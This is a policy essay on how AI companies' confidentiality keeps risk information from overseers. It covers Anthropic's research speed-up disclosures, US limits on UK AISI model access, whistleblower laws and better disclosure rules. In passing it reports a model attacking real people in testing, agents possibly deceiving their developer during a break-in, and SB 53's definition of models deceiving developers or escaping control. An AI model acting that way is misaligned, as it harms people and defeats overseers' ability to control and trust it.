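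*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private wording for which competition is a weaker excuse. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

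The public sentence left out how close the figure was and how unsure Anthropic felt, though it wasn't false. It's hard to see what a competitor would have gained from either detail. The omissions mattered because Anthropic's policy is to watch for a "dramatic acceleration" in its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of that doubt on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

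The reply about confidentiality is partly right, because at least one capable outsider, METR, saw the private figures earlier. But METR couldn't make Anthropic do anything, and legislators, who could have passed a law, had only the public version unless someone briefed them privately.

### The request to keep models from Britain

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US officials had reviewed them. Politico reported the request on 24 September 2026, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Several outlets reported in late September that Washington had stopped the two companies from sharing new models with Britain, which is partly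 true.

Nobody has identified a legal order requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the UK's AISI. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the administration "requested" this, although the headline suggests an instruction. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Such a policy doesn't bind a private company. British law didn't oblige the companies to share anything either, since AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, as a minister told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

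Anthropic and OpenAI were probably free to refuse the White House, but they would have remembered the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. A similar order would have covered AISI, and although its legal basis would have been weak, a company would have had to obey it while a court decided.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes AISI's letter acknowledging that nobody outside the United States had the model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a British minister had told the House of Lords in June that AISI was among the few organisations with both Mythos and Fable before release. AISI had caught Mythos 5 attacking real people in July. Without access to Mythos 5.1, it couldn't check whether the new version did the same.

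The official's reason would justify a short delay. If a model can break into American government systems, it makes sense to repair them before more people can use it. But AISI, an allied government's testing body, looks for the same dangers that worried the White House. Denying it access for long would make American systems less safe too.

The restriction seems to have lasted only a few weeks. In a speech on 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the US government reversed its decision after Narayan lobbied it. However, he didn't list all the models, and Google wasn't one of the two companies named in the original reports, so his speech doesn't establish whether AISI ever received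 Mythos 5.1.

British legislators can't easily find out which companies have given AISI their newest models before release. When one asked in January, Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Because the access was confidential, the public and its representatives again had to rely on someone else's word. Narayan was open about how secure the access was, warning in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

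## Legal routes to overseers, and narrower restrictions

Several laws let a researcher report a dangerous model despite her duty of secrecy, but each protects only certain people who report certain problems to certain officials. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared weren't illegal yet (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

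### Who can speak under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids them to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger, regardless of her contract. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate.

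She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A report of such a danger can qualify even if the company has broken no law.

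If the company dismisses her, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating in the meantime, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group SB 53 protects. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk probably isn't a covered employee. An older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects her if she reports a suspected violation of law to the government, but not if she reports a danger without a suspected violation.

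Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises this part of the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights. Developers with revenues above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates on the investigation.

SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government. If a Pentagon contract barred staff from discussing a project with state officials, an employee on that project couldn't safely rely on the California law. The list of recipients also leaves out journalists, foreign regulators and outside evaluators. The law doesn't define "federal authority", so a single senator may not count.

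### What companies must report

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The California Legislature defined these incidents narrowly. They are theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if any of these leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, since it killed nobody and OpenAI could have disputed whether its agents had deceived it.

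A model crossing a danger threshold in a test isn't an incident, but the company may have to mention it in its summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Large developers send this summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Companies must report to the public only when they release a model.

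Large developers must also publish a safety policy and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with revenues above $500 million, though few companies would want the publicity of a lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A shorter deadline doesn't help with dangers the law doesn't count as incidents. Utah's HB 286 would have required reports within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue, but the White House called it "unfixable" in February and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

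### Four other routes

The other laws that can override a duty of secrecy are older or broader than SB 53.

| Route | Who may speak | To whom | About what | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff who learned of the breach through work | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Breaches of the AI Act | A ban on retaliation, and no liability for breaking secrecy if the disclosure was necessary |
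| US trade-secret immunity, 18 USC 1833(b) | Any individual, including a contractor | A federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | A suspected violation of law | No civil or criminal liability under trade-secret law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A possible breach of securities law | Companies may not obstruct the report, for example by enforcing a confidentiality agreement |
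| Intelligence whistleblower channel | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | An inspector general and, through that office, the congressional intelligence committees | Serious problems or breaches of law in intelligence work | A ban on reprisals, which the government mostly enforces internally |

The European rules are the most generous. A researcher who has told the authorities and seen no proper action, generally within three months, may go to the press. She may go there first if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But she has to be reporting a breach, and the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. A company could argue that a model it uses only in its own San Francisco offices breaks no European rule. Even if that argument failed, an employee in California probably couldn't use European law to get her job back.

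The American trade-secret immunity stops a company from suing a researcher over documents she hands to an official, but it doesn't stop the company from dismissing her. It applies only if she makes the disclosure solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It wouldn't protect her if she sent test results to the Attorney General because the model frightened her but she suspected no violation. It also doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials.

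Rule 21F-17 can apply before anyone has made a report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the SEC has repeatedly used it against contract terms that might discourage reports, and needn't show that an employee kept quiet because of them. Whistleblowers made similar arguments when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements. The rule is most useful when a company is raising money, because a company that tells investors its models are well below a danger threshold may be breaking securities law if its own tests show otherwise.

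Few AI company employees could use the intelligence channel, because a company's own tests aren't intelligence work. But someone who has seen the results of an agency's classified tests shouldn't take them to California's Attorney General or a newspaper, because SB 53 doesn't authorise anyone to disclose classified information.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress is considering the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, two Republicans and three Democrats, introduced on 15 May 2025. The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, and 22 groups asked the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

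In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor. Protected reports would include those about violations of federal law connected with AI, weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and substantial and specific dangers to public safety, health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the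 Labor Department and could win her job back with double back pay.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object that it protects reports of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond". They say no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition and that courts would need years to settle its meaning. A company could cite almost any response, however weak, to argue that the employee was not protected. Their worry seems justified, because staff at an AI company will often disagree about whether new safeguards are good enough.

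### A threshold that nobody reported

Suppose a San Francisco company's published policy requires stronger safeguards before wide internal use of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In November, a safety tester finds that an unreleased model has crossed this threshold. Her managers give 2,000 employees access anyway and tell nobody outside the company.

The company has broken its own safety policy, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. It may not have missed a reporting deadline, because nobody has come to harm, so there is no incident, and if it sent its last quarterly summary in October, the next isn't due until January. The tester can report the breach to the Attorney General, and SB 53 protects her job. The trade-secret immunity covers any test report she attaches in confidence. An engineer on another team who saw the same result could report the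 breach under section 1102.5 and use the same immunity.

If the managers do add the safeguards but still tell nobody outside the company, the company has probably broken no law until the January summary is due. The immunity no longer applies, because there is no violation to suspect. The tester can still report a danger under SB 53, but the company will argue that the safeguards have removed it. The engineer has almost no protected route. The SEC might listen to either of them if the company has misled investors about the model.

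A colleague in the company's Dublin office might do better, because she could go to the EU's AI Office if she reasonably believed that the AI Act required the company to report the model. European law would protect her even if she were wrong. If the result had come from a classified test for an intelligence agency, a cleared employee would have to go to an inspector general.

The federal bill would let the tester and the engineer tell any member of Congress about their concerns over the danger. The company's main defence would then be the safeguards, which it could cite as evidence that it had responded appropriately.

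None of the American laws clearly protects a tester who tells an embedded evaluator what she knows. She would need the company's permission, and OpenAI's dismissals in October showed how uncertain the limits of that permission can be.

### People the laws leave out

The evaluator has even less protection. SB 53 covers only employees. The federal bill would add contractors, but its text defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so the bill would probably not protect its staff if they reported the company whose model they were testing. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

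A similar gap in securities law left many whistleblowers unprotected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected public-company employees who reported fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court extended its protection to contractors' employees in 2014.

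If a company dismisses a foreign researcher on an H-1B visa for speaking out, she may have to leave the country before any court hears her case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. California can't offer this, because immigration is a federal matter.

The risk of losing pay is another deterrent. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts haven't settled whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee hasn't yet earned, so an employee who wins double back pay may still recover only part of what she lost.

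Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. A California law already presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected complaints, though the employer can try to prove otherwise. Gitau and colleagues recommend the same rule for the federal bill, which would at least make the company give its reasons first.

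### Restrictions that keep less from overseers

Whistleblower laws help after a restriction has kept something important from overseers. A better-designed restriction would keep less from them to begin with.

| Restriction | What a rival gains | What an overseer gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish capability levels but not methods | Knowledge that a goal is reachable, and perhaps a hint about how | Early notice of a dangerous ability | Some scores reveal methods, and companies choose which scores to publish |
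| A fixed embargo on papers | The method, when the embargo ends | The whole paper, but late | A warning may arrive after the harm, or managers may extend the embargo |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Nothing, unless the regulator has a leak | Details that the company wouldn't publish | The company writes the report, and the regulator may lack the skill or power to act |
| Vetted outside reviewers | Little, unless a reviewer passes on secrets | An independent reading of the evidence | Reviewers depend on the company's invitation, and vetting excludes some experts |
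| An appeal against refusal to publish | Whatever the appeal panel releases | Papers that managers blocked to protect the company's image | Authors may be afraid to appeal, or the panel may be too slow |

Publishing capability levels shortens a company's lead only slightly, by about a week in the earlier invented example. The rule would suit most test scores better than figures like OpenAI's prediction record, and it wouldn't reveal dangers that come from a model's design.

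A temporary embargo can protect most of the lead that permanent secrecy would. Suppose a rival's chance of discovering or obtaining a secret method stays constant over time, and doing so takes four months on average. If the company publishes after T months, the rival's mean delay is 4 × (1 − e^(−T/4)) months. A three-month embargo gives a delay of 2.1 months, a six-month embargo gives 3.1, and permanent secrecy gives 4. A company that publishes after six months keeps more than three quarters of the benefit of never publishing. If rivals would need years to find the method, a six-month embargo keeps a much smaller share of the benefit, so a few exceptional methods might justify a longer one.

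The embargo needs a fixed end date, because otherwise a cautious manager can keep extending it. Urgent safety warnings need an exception too.

SB 53's quarterly summaries are confidential reports of this kind, but weak ones. The Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes, receives only a summary, not the full assessment, and can't order a company to stop using a model. An official who saw only a summary might miss omissions like those in Anthropic's public statement about its research speed. A regulator with its own technical staff and the right to read the full assessment would be much harder to mislead.

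Vetted reviewers could supply that expertise, as METR did at Anthropic. They would be more independent if a regulator chose them and the law required companies to admit them. Vetting should assess what a reviewer might do with the secrets, not only the reviewer's nationality.

No US law gives a company researcher an appeal when her employer refuses to publish a paper. The committee that cryptographers and the NSA agreed on in 1981 is a possible model, although it could only advise. A company panel would need the power to release a paper, or at least to disclose that managers had refused one and give the general reason. Such a panel would probably have released DeepMind's paper comparing Gemini unfavorably with GPT-4, if the scientists described it accurately. It couldn't help an author who gave up before submitting a draft.

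### Making the threshold reportable

A confidential reporting requirement would also protect many more people than SB 53, which covers only a short list of employees. If the law required companies to tell a regulator within, say, 15 days that a model had crossed a danger threshold, a company that stayed silent would be breaking the law. The engineer in the second version of the example could then report the violation under section 1102.5, and the trade-secret immunity would cover her documents. Rivals would learn nothing from the companies' reports unless they leaked from the regulator.

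Companies might respond by setting their thresholds higher or testing less, so the regulator would need a say in both. Even then, employees would have no extra protection for reporting dangers that nobody had thought to define.

Congress could create such a duty or make it harder for states to do so. A House draft in June 2026 would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft also included whistleblower protections but would have blocked state laws on model development for three years.

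A later bill by the same two sponsors, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. Her version would let California add a duty to report thresholds, while the original wording might not. A federal bill that protected only reports of federal violations wouldn't cover an employee who reported a breach of California's rules.

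Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs as eager to investigate AI companies. Democrats will still need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, to enact any of these bills. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees interest from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.
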